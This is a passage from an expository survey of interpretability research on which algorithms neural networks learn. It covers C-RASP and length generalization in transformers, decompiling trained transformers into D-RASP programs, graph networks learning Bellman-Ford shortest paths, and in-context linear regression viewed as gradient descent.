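For 10110 it checks that 3 is greater than 2. Counts can also contain other counts. If $a$ is an opening bracket and $b$ a closing one, a string is properly nested when

$$\#[a] = \#[b] \quad\text{and}\quad \#\big[\,\#[b] > \#[a]\,\big] = 0.$$

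The second part counts the positions at which closing brackets so far outnumber opening ones. This happens at the third symbol of $abba$, so the program rejects the string even though the totals match.

Strings that contain only ones show that no C-RASP program computes parity. On such a string, any statement about the current symbol has the same value at every position. If the statement is true, its count grows by one at each position, and if it is false, its count stays at zero. A weighted sum of these counts has the form $\alpha i + \beta$ at position $i$, so a comparison between the sum and a constant can change value only a few times before it settles. Once a statement settles, its count also has the form $\alpha i + \beta$, so the same argument applies to nested counts. Every statement in the program therefore eventually stays true or stays false, but parity changes at every position.

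This argument depends on the strings being arbitrarily long. If a string contains at most $2k$ ones, a program can list the even numbers, as Zetzsche and colleagues point out:

$$\#[1]=0 \;\text{ or }\; \#[1]=2 \;\text{ or }\; \dots \;\text{ or }\; \#[1]=2k.$$

This takes 26 comparisons for strings of up to 50 bits and 251 for strings of up to 500 bits. The test strings in any real experiment have a maximum length, so strictly speaking parity does have a C-RASP program for them. But that program gets longer as the maximum length increases, while the program for majority stays the same.

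### Does C-RASP predict length generalization?

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), Xinting Huang, Andy Yang and others proved that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on every task in C-RASP. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues summarize the proof's assumptions in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). The learner sees the inputs up to some length and chooses a transformer that fits them perfectly, with a preference for simple transformers. It considers only transformers with finite numerical precision whose position-dependent interactions are determined by relative distance and vanish beyond a certain distance. As the training length grows, the learner eventually settles on an algorithm that also works on longer inputs.

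The theorem assumes the preference for simple solutions and doesn't involve gradient descent, so experiments are needed to test whether real training behaves similarly. It mostly did in the 2025 experiments, where transformers trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols generalized to longer ones on tasks in C-RASP, such as majority, and failed to do so on tasks outside it, such as parity.

Predicting failure requires a proof that no program exists, and until recently researchers had to find a separate proof for each task. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) automated this for regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize, in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. One example of a regular language is $(ab+bbaa)^*$, the set of strings made by joining any number of blocks, each either $ab$ or $bbaa$.

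This language is in C-RASP, but the very similar $(ab+aabb)^*$ is not. We can see the difficulty by keeping a running total that goes up by one for each $a$ and down by one for each $b$:

| String | In $(ab+aabb)^*$? | Running total after each symbol |
|---|---|---|
| $aabbaabb$ | Yes | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 |
| $abaababb$ | No | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 |

Both strings have two $a$'s that bring the total to 1, two that bring it to 2, two $b$'s that bring it back to 1 and two that bring it to 0. In the second string the total illegally rises to 2 an extra time, but the counts still match because it could have reached 2 in the short first block and didn't.

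This trick doesn't work with blocks of $ab$ and $bbaa$. The short block raises the total to 1 and the long one lowers it to −2, so a short block cannot offset an extra drop to −2. A program can check at every position whether more $b$'s have brought the total to −2 than to −1. The table rules out only simple programs for the other language, and ruling out all programs requires the full algebraic proof.

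Yang and colleagues' test starts with the language's syntactic monoid, a table of all the effects that strings can have on the machine. It then looks for running totals that stay within fixed limits and uses them to tell those effects apart. If the totals separate all the effects, the language is in C-RASP. Yang and colleagues prove that if some effects remain unseparated and no further total helps, the language is not in C-RASP. The test runs in time polynomial in the size of the monoid, though the monoid can be much larger than the machine.

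The proof also shows that the regular languages in C-RASP are built from bracket languages with a limited nesting depth. According to a classical theorem from 1965, every finite-state machine breaks down into simple groups and flip-flops, which store only the last instruction they received, but C-RASP contains neither. Since all non-trivial finite groups are outside C-RASP, the hypothesis predicts that transformers won't learn to track even three items through permutation sequences of unlimited length.

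To test the predictions, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 125 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. The transformers had to report the machine's state after every symbol. They had no position encodings, and separator tokens between the symbols prevented them from getting the answer directly from the latest symbol. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training length on languages in C-RASP, but usually collapsed soon after that length on the others. The pattern held with ten times as much training data, and for 50 more complex languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

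The main results show the best run for each language. The team chose the settings that did best on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starts until five runs were perfect on the training lengths. This selection makes success look easier than it is, but it also strengthens the negative results, because the languages outside C-RASP failed even with this advantage. Averages over the five runs showed the same separation between languages inside and outside C-RASP.

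Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell had concluded, more pessimistically, that transformers generalize only on a smaller class of regular languages. Yang and colleagues note that Li and Cotterell tested only three languages that are in C-RASP but outside the smaller class. Li and Cotterell also trained networks to classify whole strings as correct or incorrect, while Yang and colleagues gave feedback at every step. The newer experiments are stronger evidence because they cover many more languages, but which languages transformers generalize on may still depend on the kind of training signal.

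### How long the training inputs must be

The 2025 theorem guarantees success once the training inputs are long enough, but it doesn't give the required length. Andy Yang, Pascal Bergsträßer and others proved in 2026 that no computable bound on this length exists for C-RASP as a whole.

Suppose we know that some program of at most a certain size solves the task. The training inputs must be long enough to distinguish it from every wrong program within that size limit. A sufficient length always exists, since there are only finitely many programs to compare, but the 2026 result shows that no general procedure can compute one from the size limit. A small program can agree with the right one on all strings up to an enormous length and then differ on a longer string.

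Yet in experiments a training length of 50 is often enough. Zetzsche and colleagues tried to close this gap by studying two fragments of C-RASP that do have computable bounds. One prohibits counts inside counts. The other allows them but prohibits negative coefficients, so a program can't subtract one count from another. They proved that the number of training examples needed for either fragment is at most exponential in the size of the program, whereas the previous bound was doubly exponential.

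The program's size therefore matters as well as its existence. A program that checks whether there are more than $k$ ones has to store only the number $k$, which takes about $\log k$ symbols. The bound is exponential in the program's size, so for this task it is only polynomial in $k$. The program for parity with at most $2k$ ones needs $k+1$ comparisons, so its bound is exponential in $k$. In the experiments, transformers generalized almost perfectly on the first task but failed on the second at moderate values of $k$.

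These results fit the word "short" in the original conjecture, but they don't fully explain the failures because the bound is only an upper limit. Both fragments also leave out some easy tasks, such as repeating the block $ab$ any number of times, which is in C-RASP and which transformers generalize on readily.

Another limit concerns chain of thought. Kraus and colleagues show that parity has a C-RASP program, with some help from position information, if the transformer can write intermediate tokens. It alternates between E for even and O for odd, starting with E, and stops when it has written one more token than there are ones in the input. For 1101 it writes E, O, E, O, and the last letter gives the answer, odd.

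However, they also prove that with a finite set of tokens, every yes-or-no task that has a C-RASP program of this kind is in $\text{TC}^0$, the same class that limits transformers without written steps. Chain of thought lets a transformer express any computation, but if $\text{TC}^0$ and $\text{NC}^1$ differ, no written trace of this kind lets a transformer generalize to longer inputs when tracking five items.

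Letting the set of tokens grow with the problem gets around this. Each memory cell has a unique "signpost" token, and the transformer writes down changes, such as "from 0 to 1", instead of values. It can then find a cell's current value by counting how often the cell changed to and from each value, without locating the most recent entry. Kraus and colleagues found that signposts and records of changes could improve length generalization on parity, permutations and logical formulas, where transformers trained from scratch otherwise failed.

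### Turning a trained transformer into a program

All of this evidence is about behaviour, and a transformer that generalizes to longer strings might still use a method very different from a RASP program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis more directly by translating the weights of trained transformers into programs.

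Their language is D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. Its programs start with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. The select operation scores each pair of positions, and the aggregate operation turns the scores into weights with a softmax, as real attention does. The project operation uses a table to convert a variable into scores for the next token. Under some restrictions on these tables, and with rounded values, D-RASP programs that don't use positions can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs.

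The translation follows every path through the network. In the first layer, the residual stream is the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention score multiplies one such sum by another, so it splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token and position with position. Each term becomes one line of the program. The network's internal coordinates disappear from these lines, leaving tables with a row for each token or position, much like those Elhage and colleagues obtained from their attention-only transformers.

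For a transformer with one layer and one head, the resulting program has 13 lines. The number of lines grows very quickly with depth. In a layer with four heads, each existing variable produces four new ones, and splitting the MLP into a separate function for each variable then doubles the total. Two starting variables become 20 after the first layer, 200 after the second, 2,000 after the third and 20,000 after the fourth. In the fourth layer, each of the four heads computes a score for every pair of the 2,000 variables it can read, which accounts for 16 million of the full program's 16,201,616 lines.

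The translation is exact only if layer normalization is linear. Normally it isn't, because it divides by a standard deviation that varies between inputs. Huang and colleagues replace this division with fixed multipliers, which they train to keep the outputs as close as possible to the original network's.

The method then prunes the program. Each part gets an adjustable gate, and training tries to preserve the original outputs while a penalty pushes as many gates as possible to close. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes whole groups of them. It also tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with simple standard ones, such as "the key equals the query". If none fits, a person has to inspect what is left.

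Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs. For tasks with several output tokens, all of them have to match. They compare the program's answers with the network's rather than with the correct ones, so a program for a faulty network should reproduce the network's faults.

The 16-million-line program came from a transformer that finds the most frequent symbol in a string. After pruning, it had three lines:

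1. average the tokens over all positions
2. use the share of each symbol as its score
3. apply the softmax

A one-layer network for the same task started with 56 lines and ended up with an equivalent program.

### The copying program

In another task, the network receives a list of different numbers and has to repeat it. In slightly simplified notation, the extracted program is:

```
1. s1 = select(query = pos, key = pos, where key == query - 1)
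2. a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
3. s2 = select(query = token, key = a1, where key == query)
4. a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
5. logits = project(a2, same token)
6. prediction = softmax(logits + bias)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9, and the network has already repeated the first two numbers. BOS marks the beginning of the input and SEP separates the list from the copy.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
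|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | SEP | 14 | 23 |
| a1, the previous token | | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | SEP | 14 |

Lines 1 and 2 label every position with the token before it. The current token is 23, so line 3 finds the position labelled 23, which is position 4. Line 4 retrieves the token there, 6, and line 5 predicts it. At SEP, special rules retrieve the first number of the list. When there are no numbers left to copy, the bias in line 6 favours the end marker.

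This is an induction head, the mechanism that completes "Neel" with "Nanda". Lines 1 and 2 are in one attention layer, and lines 3 and 4 are in the next. Zhou and colleagues had proposed this mechanism for copying lists without repetitions, and the pipeline recovered it from the weights automatically. Because the matching number could be anywhere, a standard circuit would need connections from every position to the answer. The program describes all of these connections in one line.

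The program also shows where copying should fail. If a number appears twice in the list, line 3 finds two matches and line 4 averages the tokens that follow them. Networks can avoid this by matching pairs of tokens, and Huang and colleagues extracted programs for lists in which every pair of neighbours is unique. But in a random string made from two symbols, any pattern of fixed length will eventually repeat. Huang and colleagues found no transformer that generalized to longer strings on that version of the task.

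Even the successful program doesn't strictly work at every length, because it uses a softmax. If a matching position scores 10 and all others score 0, it gets 99% of the attention among 150 positions but only about 60% among 15,000. A network with fixed weights can therefore run the right algorithm and still fail on long enough inputs.

Other extracted programs are less tidy. In the sorting program, neither the attention table nor the elementwise function matched a standard one. Each number attends mainly to numbers that are slightly larger, and the function picks the strongest candidate. After the largest number, attention spreads over many positions, and the function outputs the end marker.

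The program for brackets nested up to four deep solves a different problem. Attention computes averages, but the rule depends on an absolute number of open brackets. The program compares the shares of opening and closing brackets with the share of BOS. Since there is exactly one BOS, its share is one divided by the number of positions, and another opening bracket is allowed only if

$$\text{share}(a) - \text{share}(b) < 4 \times \text{share}(\text{BOS}).$$

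Multiplying by the number of positions turns this into a comparison of counts, as in C-RASP.

### How often extraction worked

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on lengths 51 to 150. They tried many settings for each task and kept the network that generalized best, along with some others for comparison. A network counted as generalizing if it got at least 90% of inputs right at lengths 101 to 150.

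| | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, generalizing | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks, not generalizing | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, generalizing | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, not generalizing | 3 | 0 |

The successful decompilations are good evidence that these networks run short programs. Pruning starts from the network's own weights, so the resulting program doesn't just happen to give the same answers. The algorithms also tend to recur across training runs. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts on each of the eight generalizing tasks. All ten programs for finding the most frequent symbol were identical. For copying lists, the method could decompile seven of the ten networks, which yielded three versions of the program.

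However, a program that counts as short can still contain a large table, because the method counts lines and not the contents of the tables. For a task that continues a sequence of numbers, one line contains a table that maps 12 to 13, 13 to 14 and so on. This lookup table works on longer sequences only because the network saw all the numbers during training.

Huang and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign that networks that don't generalize use more entangled mechanisms. This inference is much weaker, because most of the failures occurred at the method's first step, when replacing layer normalization with fixed multipliers changed the network's answers too much. That shows the network depends on layer normalization, but not that it lacks a simple algorithm.

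For the bracket languages, for example, the method found programs for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed for depth 3, although that network was perfectly accurate up to length 150. The depth-3 task does have a short program, which we get by replacing the 4 in the inequality above with a 3. The network may have learned a different algorithm, or the same one in a form that the pipeline couldn't simplify.

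The same doubt applies to networks that are still being trained. One checkpoint of a copying network was 99.9% accurate up to length 50 and 99.2% accurate at lengths 51 to 100, yet the pipeline could not decompile it, though it could decompile the network by the end of training. The earlier checkpoint was probably already using something close to an induction head.

Some of the failed networks were poor tests of the hypothesis. At the training lengths, the network for binary addition got only half the inputs right, and the one for parity got 94%. Another network, for a formal language, had an accuracy of 88.3% on the longest strings, below the 90% threshold for generalization.

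Huang and colleagues also examined six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs. When they required the programs to match these networks only up to length 50, they could decompile three of the six. A fairly simple program described what those three had learned, but it stopped being accurate on longer inputs. The other three still could not be decompiled, even at lengths where they were almost always right, which is better evidence for an entangled mechanism.

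The repeated runs show an even weaker link between generalization and successful decompilation. For lists with unique pairs, all ten networks generalized but only seven could be decompiled. For three interleaved majority problems, none of the ten reached the threshold for generalization, yet the method decompiled two. Over all eighty runs, 56 networks generalized and 56 could be decompiled, but the two groups were not identical.

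Some successes on longer inputs may not reflect a general algorithm either. In one of the formal languages, a string of the symbols 0, 1 and 2 is correct if its last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Yang and colleagues point out that C-RASP can't define this language, because doing so requires finding the most recent symbol that isn't a 2. Yet Huang and colleagues' network was 100% accurate up to length 150, probably because long runs of 2s are rare in random strings, so looking back a few places is nearly always enough. The pipeline failed to extract a program for this network, and there may have been no general program to find.

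The results also depend on how a transformer represents positions. Huang and colleagues used absolute position encodings, as in GPT-2, with a separate learned vector for each position. One of their networks learned to recognize strings of an even number of $a$'s, generalized perfectly up to length 150, and could be decompiled. Without position information, this task is parity on strings of ones, which has no C-RASP program. The task is easy in an extended version of C-RASP that can test whether a position is odd or even, so changing the position encoding can give a short program to a task that had none.

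Each network in these experiments had at most four layers and learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, though parts of one might.

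## Shortest paths in graph neural networks

In the cases so far, researchers trained a general-purpose network and then asked which algorithm it had learned. With graph neural networks, they often choose an architecture to suit an algorithm they already know. If networks learn whatever is easy for their architecture, we should be able to predict which algorithm these networks will learn.

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like towns joined by roads. The task is to find the length of the shortest route from one node, the source, to each of the others.

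### Messages and distances

A graph neural network keeps a vector $h_v$ for every node $v$. In each round, every node gathers messages from its neighbours and then updates its own vector:

$$h_v^{(k)} = f_{\text{up}}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\; \underset{u \in N(v)}{\text{AGG}}\; f_{\text{msg}}\big(h_u^{(k-1)}, w_{uv}\big)\Big).$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$ and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The functions $f_{\text{msg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ are small MLPs, and AGG combines the messages by taking their sum, average, maximum or minimum. Every node uses the same two MLPs, so a trained network can run on a graph of any size.

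The Bellman-Ford algorithm keeps one number per node, the length of the shortest route found so far. The source starts at 0 and all other nodes start at infinity. In each round, every node checks whether a route through a neighbour would be shorter:

$$d_v^{(k)} = \min_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \left(d_u^{(k-1)} + w_{uv}\right), \qquad w_{vv} = 0.$$

An example graph has a source node S and three other nodes, A, B and C. Its edges are S–A (length 4), S–B (length 1), A–B (length 2), A–C (length 1) and B–C (length 5).

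| Round | Messages to A from S, B, C and itself | Messages to C from A, B and itself | Distances of S, A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0, ∞, ∞, ∞ |
| 1 | 4, ∞, ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞, ∞ | 0, 4, 1, ∞ |
| 2 | 4, 3, ∞, 4 | 5, 6, ∞ | 0, 3, 1, 5 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 6, 3 | 4, 6, 5 | 0, 3, 1, 4 |

After $k$ rounds, each node stores the length of the shortest route to it that uses at most $k$ edges. The shortest route to C goes through B and A, so it has three edges and the algorithm needs all three rounds to find it.

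The table also describes a graph neural network whose vectors each contain a single number, with a very large number in place of infinity. The message function adds the neighbour's distance to the edge length, AGG takes the minimum, and the update function passes the result on. The architecture already supplies the rounds, the neighbours and the minimum, so the network only has to learn an addition, which a single ReLU neuron can do.

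### Algorithmic alignment

In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) turned this observation into a general theory. They proved that an MLP reading the whole graph at once can represent anything a graph neural network can, so expressive power doesn't explain why the graph network learns better. But the MLP would have to learn the entire loop, with separate weights for every node and every round.

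Their definition of *algorithmic alignment* divides a network into $n$ modules, such as its message and update functions. Suppose the network computes the target function $g$ when module $i$ computes $f_i$. Let $C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta)$ be the number of examples a module needs to learn $f_i$ with an error below $\epsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. The network aligns with $g$ at level $M$ if

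$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta) \le M.$$

A small $M$ means that a few modules, each learning a simple step, are enough. The theorem then says that the whole network can learn $g$ from $M$ examples, with an error and a failure rate of the same order as $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. It makes three assumptions:

- A small change in the training inputs causes only a small change in the function a module learns.
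- The modules train one after another, and each gets the correct intermediate results as labels.
- The learned modules magnify differences between inputs by no more than a fixed factor.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption, that the network is trained with labels for the intermediate results. Ordinary training provides only the final answer, and adding intermediate results can make a nearly impossible task easy, as it did for sparse parity. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels aren't available in practice and leave the analysis of ordinary training to future work.

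To compute the sum of $(X_i - X_j)^2$ over all pairs of $\ell$ objects, a graph neural network learns the squared difference once and applies it to every pair, while an MLP has to learn it separately for each pair. The bound on the number of examples needed is therefore about $\ell^2$ times larger for the MLP, or 625 times larger for 25 objects. These are upper bounds, so the actual gap may be smaller.

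Xu and colleagues made sure that every network fitted its training data perfectly, then compared accuracy on new examples. One task was to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable of 25 treasures. An MLP got 9% right, while a network that applied one shared MLP to each treasure and added up the results got 96%. When they sorted the treasures by value, the MLP got 100%, because it only had to subtract one fixed input from another.

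The shortest-path task was a game in which a player must defeat a particular monster at the lowest total cost, usually by beating weaker ones along the way. The cost of each fight depended on the distance travelled and the difference in level, and the networks had to learn this rule as well. Only graph neural networks with at least four rounds of message passing generalized well.

That supports the theory, but Bellman-Ford needs seven rounds for the longest routes in the game, and networks with four rounds did almost as well as those with seven (94% against 95%). Xu and colleagues explain this with a faster algorithm that searches from both ends and joins the two routes in the middle. This is plausible, but they chose the algorithm to fit the number of rounds and didn't check whether the networks' weights implement it. The networks could also have learned a less exact method.

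### When a small loss guarantees the algorithm

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, found a case in which the training loss itself can certify the algorithm. Their network takes the minimum of its messages and trains on a few small graphs, most of them simple paths. The loss includes a sparsity penalty:

$$\text{loss} = \text{mean absolute error} + \eta \times (\text{number of nonzero parameters}).$$

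They prove that if the loss is within a small enough $\epsilon$ of its lowest possible value, the network approximates $K$ rounds of Bellman-Ford on every graph, whatever its size. Each predicted distance is between $1 - M\epsilon$ and $1 + M\epsilon$ times the true $K$-round distance, where $M$ is now the number of reachable nodes in the training set.

The proof works by counting parameters. Suppose the network has two rounds, and its message and update functions are two-layer MLPs. Each message function needs two weights in its first layer, one for the neighbour's distance and one for the edge length, and one weight in its second layer. Each update function needs one weight per layer, so the network needs five weights per round, or ten in total.

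The training graphs are chosen so that no network with fewer than ten nonzero parameters can fit them well, while a network that implements Bellman-Ford fits them perfectly with exactly ten. An eleventh parameter would raise the training objective by more than $\epsilon$, so a network within $\epsilon$ of the minimum has too few parameters to encode a lookup table or a set of heuristics. Paths with different edge lengths then determine the values of the remaining weights, except that the network can multiply all distances by some number in the first round if it divides them by the same number in the second.

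This result doesn't show that gradient descent will reach such a low loss, although it is often summarized as a proof that the network learns Bellman-Ford. The number of nonzero parameters also changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues penalized the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead. Training approached the predicted weights, and the test error on graphs with up to 200 nodes was 0.006, compared with 0.288 without the penalty. When they applied the two-round network three times in a row to compute six rounds, the error on graphs with 1,000 nodes was 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it.

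In a follow-up, *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result using only $K+1$ training paths and a penalty that gradient descent can use directly. However, the strength of the penalty and the edge lengths in the training set grow exponentially with $K$. They too leave open whether gradient descent reaches the solution. The input format also strongly affected their experimental results. On random graphs with 64 nodes, the test error was about 0.0035 when the input marked the source node and 0.97 when it didn't.

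### What MINAR found in the weights

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) repeated this training with two rounds and used an automated tool, also called MINAR, to look for the circuit. For each connection, the tool estimates how much activation patching would change the output. It then builds a circuit out of high-scoring paths from input to output.

The tool found the ten connections, out of 18,240, that the theory predicts. Those ten alone had a test error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578, and removing them raised the error to about 21,871. This is unusually good evidence because the theory specified the circuit before anyone looked for it. The case was also easy for the tool, since ranking the connections by the size of their weights found the same ten, presumably because the penalty had shrunk the others.

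The full network generalized after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the ten connections didn't work on their own until about 3,000. Before that, the network used a larger circuit, which the penalty gradually pruned. He and colleagues found that, unlike the memorized answers in modular addition, the extra connections were necessary until training made the method more compact.

Transformers seem to solve this task differently. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict shortest paths on graphs with up to 10 nodes. The transformers' internal representation of the graph correlated with a spectral decomposition, which uses eigenvectors to give the edges coordinates that reflect how they are connected. Cohen and colleagues used this finding to design an approximate algorithm that builds a route by repeatedly choosing the next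 node that looks best according to these coordinates. The correlation is much weaker evidence than a ten-weight circuit, but it fits the idea that the preferred algorithm depends on the architecture.

He and colleagues then trained a graph neural network on two tasks at once, shortest paths and breadth-first search. Breadth-first search spreads outwards from the source one edge at a time and marks every node it reaches. The network got every reachability answer in the test set right, but it wasn't running a separate search. It computed its score for "reachable" as

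$$-0.2927\,h + 2.6463,$$

where $h$ is its internal value for the shortest distance. The score is positive when $h$ is below about 9, and unreachable nodes have enormous distances. This is a sensible shortcut, but a reachable node at the end of a long enough route should get the wrong answer. The test set didn't reveal this.

Their last experiment used seven tasks based on CLRS, the standard benchmark for *neural algorithmic reasoning*, or training networks to carry out known algorithms. CLRS covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and is named after the textbook authors' initials. Networks train on small inputs, usually with the algorithm's intermediate states as "hints", and are then tested on much larger ones.

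A single network shared by all seven tasks got 98% on breadth-first search, 83% on Bellman-Ford and 36% on depth-first search. Depth-first search follows one path at a time and has to remember where to turn back, which may be why it is poorly suited to a network that passes messages in parallel. The circuits for three algorithms that use edge lengths overlapped heavily, as did those for depth-first search and two tasks that people usually solve with it. From this overlap, we can identify which connections the tasks share, but not which algorithms those connections carry out.

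### A matching structure is not enough

In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (October 2026), a paper on recognizing textures in images, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues object to inferring a network's algorithm from its architecture. They call an interpretation *generic* if it applies to every setting of the weights, and *specific* if it depends on the weights that training produced. Algorithmic alignment is generic because a graph neural network with random weights matches the structure of Bellman-Ford just as well as a trained one, even though the random network's answers are useless. Ordinary training may produce weights with no clear relation to the intended algorithm, which the paper calls the algorithmic alignment gap.

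Zhang and colleagues propose starting training from weights that already implement a known algorithm and limiting how far the weights can move. This is useful for building interpretable networks, but we learn little from it about what networks learn naturally, because the researchers put the algorithm there. Even small weight changes can also break some algorithms, as the fragility of Chiang and Cholak's parity transformer shows.

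*Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) trained a graph neural network on breadth-first search from 23 random initializations, giving the correct set of reached nodes as a hint at every step. The 6,000 training graphs had at most 16 nodes. Six of the trained networks failed on deep, dense graphs even though they had reproduced every hint on every training graph. On a graph with 1,024 nodes, one of the six was exact until step 16, but by step 17 it had marked every node as reached.

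Each node's number of neighbours, an input that breadth-first search doesn't need, caused the failure. Values as high as those in the dense test graphs were rare in training, and they pushed the networks' internal state towards "reached". Setting this input to a typical value repaired all six networks without retraining, and adding 200 dense graphs to the training set prevented the failure. Some of the benchmark's own networks didn't have this input but failed in a similar way, and Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi don't know why.

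These networks had a suitable architecture and were trained on perfect answers and perfect intermediate steps, but they still hadn't learned the general algorithm. Convincing evidence that a network has learned an algorithm therefore has to include its trained weights. Such evidence exists for two-round Bellman-Ford, where the surviving weights match the predicted ones and the circuit works without the rest of the network.

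For larger networks, whose weights nobody can list in advance, we could use activation patching to test the individual steps. In the four-node graph, A has distance 3 and C has distance 5 after the second round. If we overwrite A's distance with 2, a network running Bellman-Ford should give C a final distance of 3 instead of 4. If we overwrite it with 10, C should stay at 5, because the route through A is no longer the shortest. The test should include long routes and nodes with many neighbors, since the six failing networks would have passed on graphs like those in their training set.

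## Regression from examples in the prompt

In each case so far, one rule turned every input into its answer. In *in-context learning*, the rule changes from prompt to prompt, and the network has to infer it from examples in the prompt. A language model that reads "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" can continue with "dog", although its weights don't change as it reads. So the weights must already contain some method of learning from examples.

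Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, studied this with numbers instead of words. For each prompt, they drew a hidden list $w$ of 20 random weights. The prompt contained pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a random list of 20 numbers and $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. It ended with a new $x$, and the transformer had to predict the matching $y$. The transformer had 12 layers and was trained on 64 new prompts in each of 500,000 steps.

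Errors are scaled so that always answering 0 gives an error of 1. The trained network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples, just enough to determine $w$ exactly, and 0.0006 after 40. The network can't have been recalling weights from training, because even the best match among the 32 million lists of weights it had seen would give an error of about 0.2.

### Candidate algorithms

With one input number, the rule is $y = wx$ plus some noise, and the network has to estimate the slope $w$. Suppose the examples are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, the new input is 3, and the noise has variance 1. Then $\sum x_i^2 = 5$ and $\sum x_iy_i = 8$. There are several ways to proceed:

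- *Least squares* picks the slope with the smallest total squared error, $\sum x_iy_i / \sum x_i^2 = 8/5$.
- *Ridge regression* also penalizes large slopes, which gives $\sum x_iy_i / (\sum x_i^2 + \lambda)$. If the slopes come from a normal distribution around zero, the best $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the slopes. If both are 1, the slope is $8/6$.
- *Gradient descent* starts from a slope of 0 and repeatedly adds $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum (y_i - wx_i)x_i$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.2$ the slopes are 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, so each step halves the distance to 1.6.
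- *Newton's iteration* is a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. It improves an estimate $m$ of $1/\sum x_i^2$ by replacing it with $2m - m^2\sum x_i^2$, and its slope is $m\sum x_iy_i$. Starting from $m = 0.1$, the slopes are 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.594.
- *Bayesian averaging over the training tasks* considers only slopes that occurred in training and weights each by $\exp(-\frac12\sum(y_i-wx_i)^2)$. If those slopes were 1 and 3, their squared errors are 2 and 10, so slope 1 gets 98% of the weight.

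| Algorithm | Slope | Prediction for $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.60 | 4.80 |
| Ridge regression | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| Gradient descent, three steps | 1.40 | 4.20 |
| Newton's iteration, three updates | 1.59 | 4.78 |
| Averaging over slopes 1 and 3 | 1.04 | 3.11 |

Gradient descent takes eight steps to reach the slope that Newton's iteration reaches in three updates, and each further update doubles the number of steps needed to match it. But both end up at the least-squares answer, so we can't tell from a network's final predictions which of the two it uses.

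### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single attention layer can take a gradient step. They removed the softmax, which leaves *linear attention*, and put each $x_i$ and its $y_i$ into one token. Starting from zero weights, the prediction after one step is

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

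This has the form of an attention head that uses the $x_i$ as keys and the new $x$ as the query, and copies the $y_i$. In the example, it computes $0.1 \times (2\times3 + 3\times6) = 2.4$, which is three times the first slope of 0.8.

The same layer also subtracts the current prediction for each example from its $y_i$, so that 2 and 3 become 1.2 and 1.4. A second layer can apply the same formula to these remainders. It adds $0.1 \times (1.2\times3 + 1.4\times6) = 1.2$, and the total of 3.6 matches the prediction after two gradient steps.

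Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a linear attention layer on problems with ten inputs and ten examples. Apart from a scaling factor that doesn't affect the output, its weights matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. The trained layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. This is convincing evidence that the layer had learned gradient descent.

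The evidence is weaker for deeper networks, which usually did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant called GD++ described them well. Before each step, it replaces every $x_j$ with $(I - \gamma XX^\top)x_j$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. This shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. Matching a five-layer network required tuning ten extra numbers, and averaging the network's weights with those of the construction now increased the loss.

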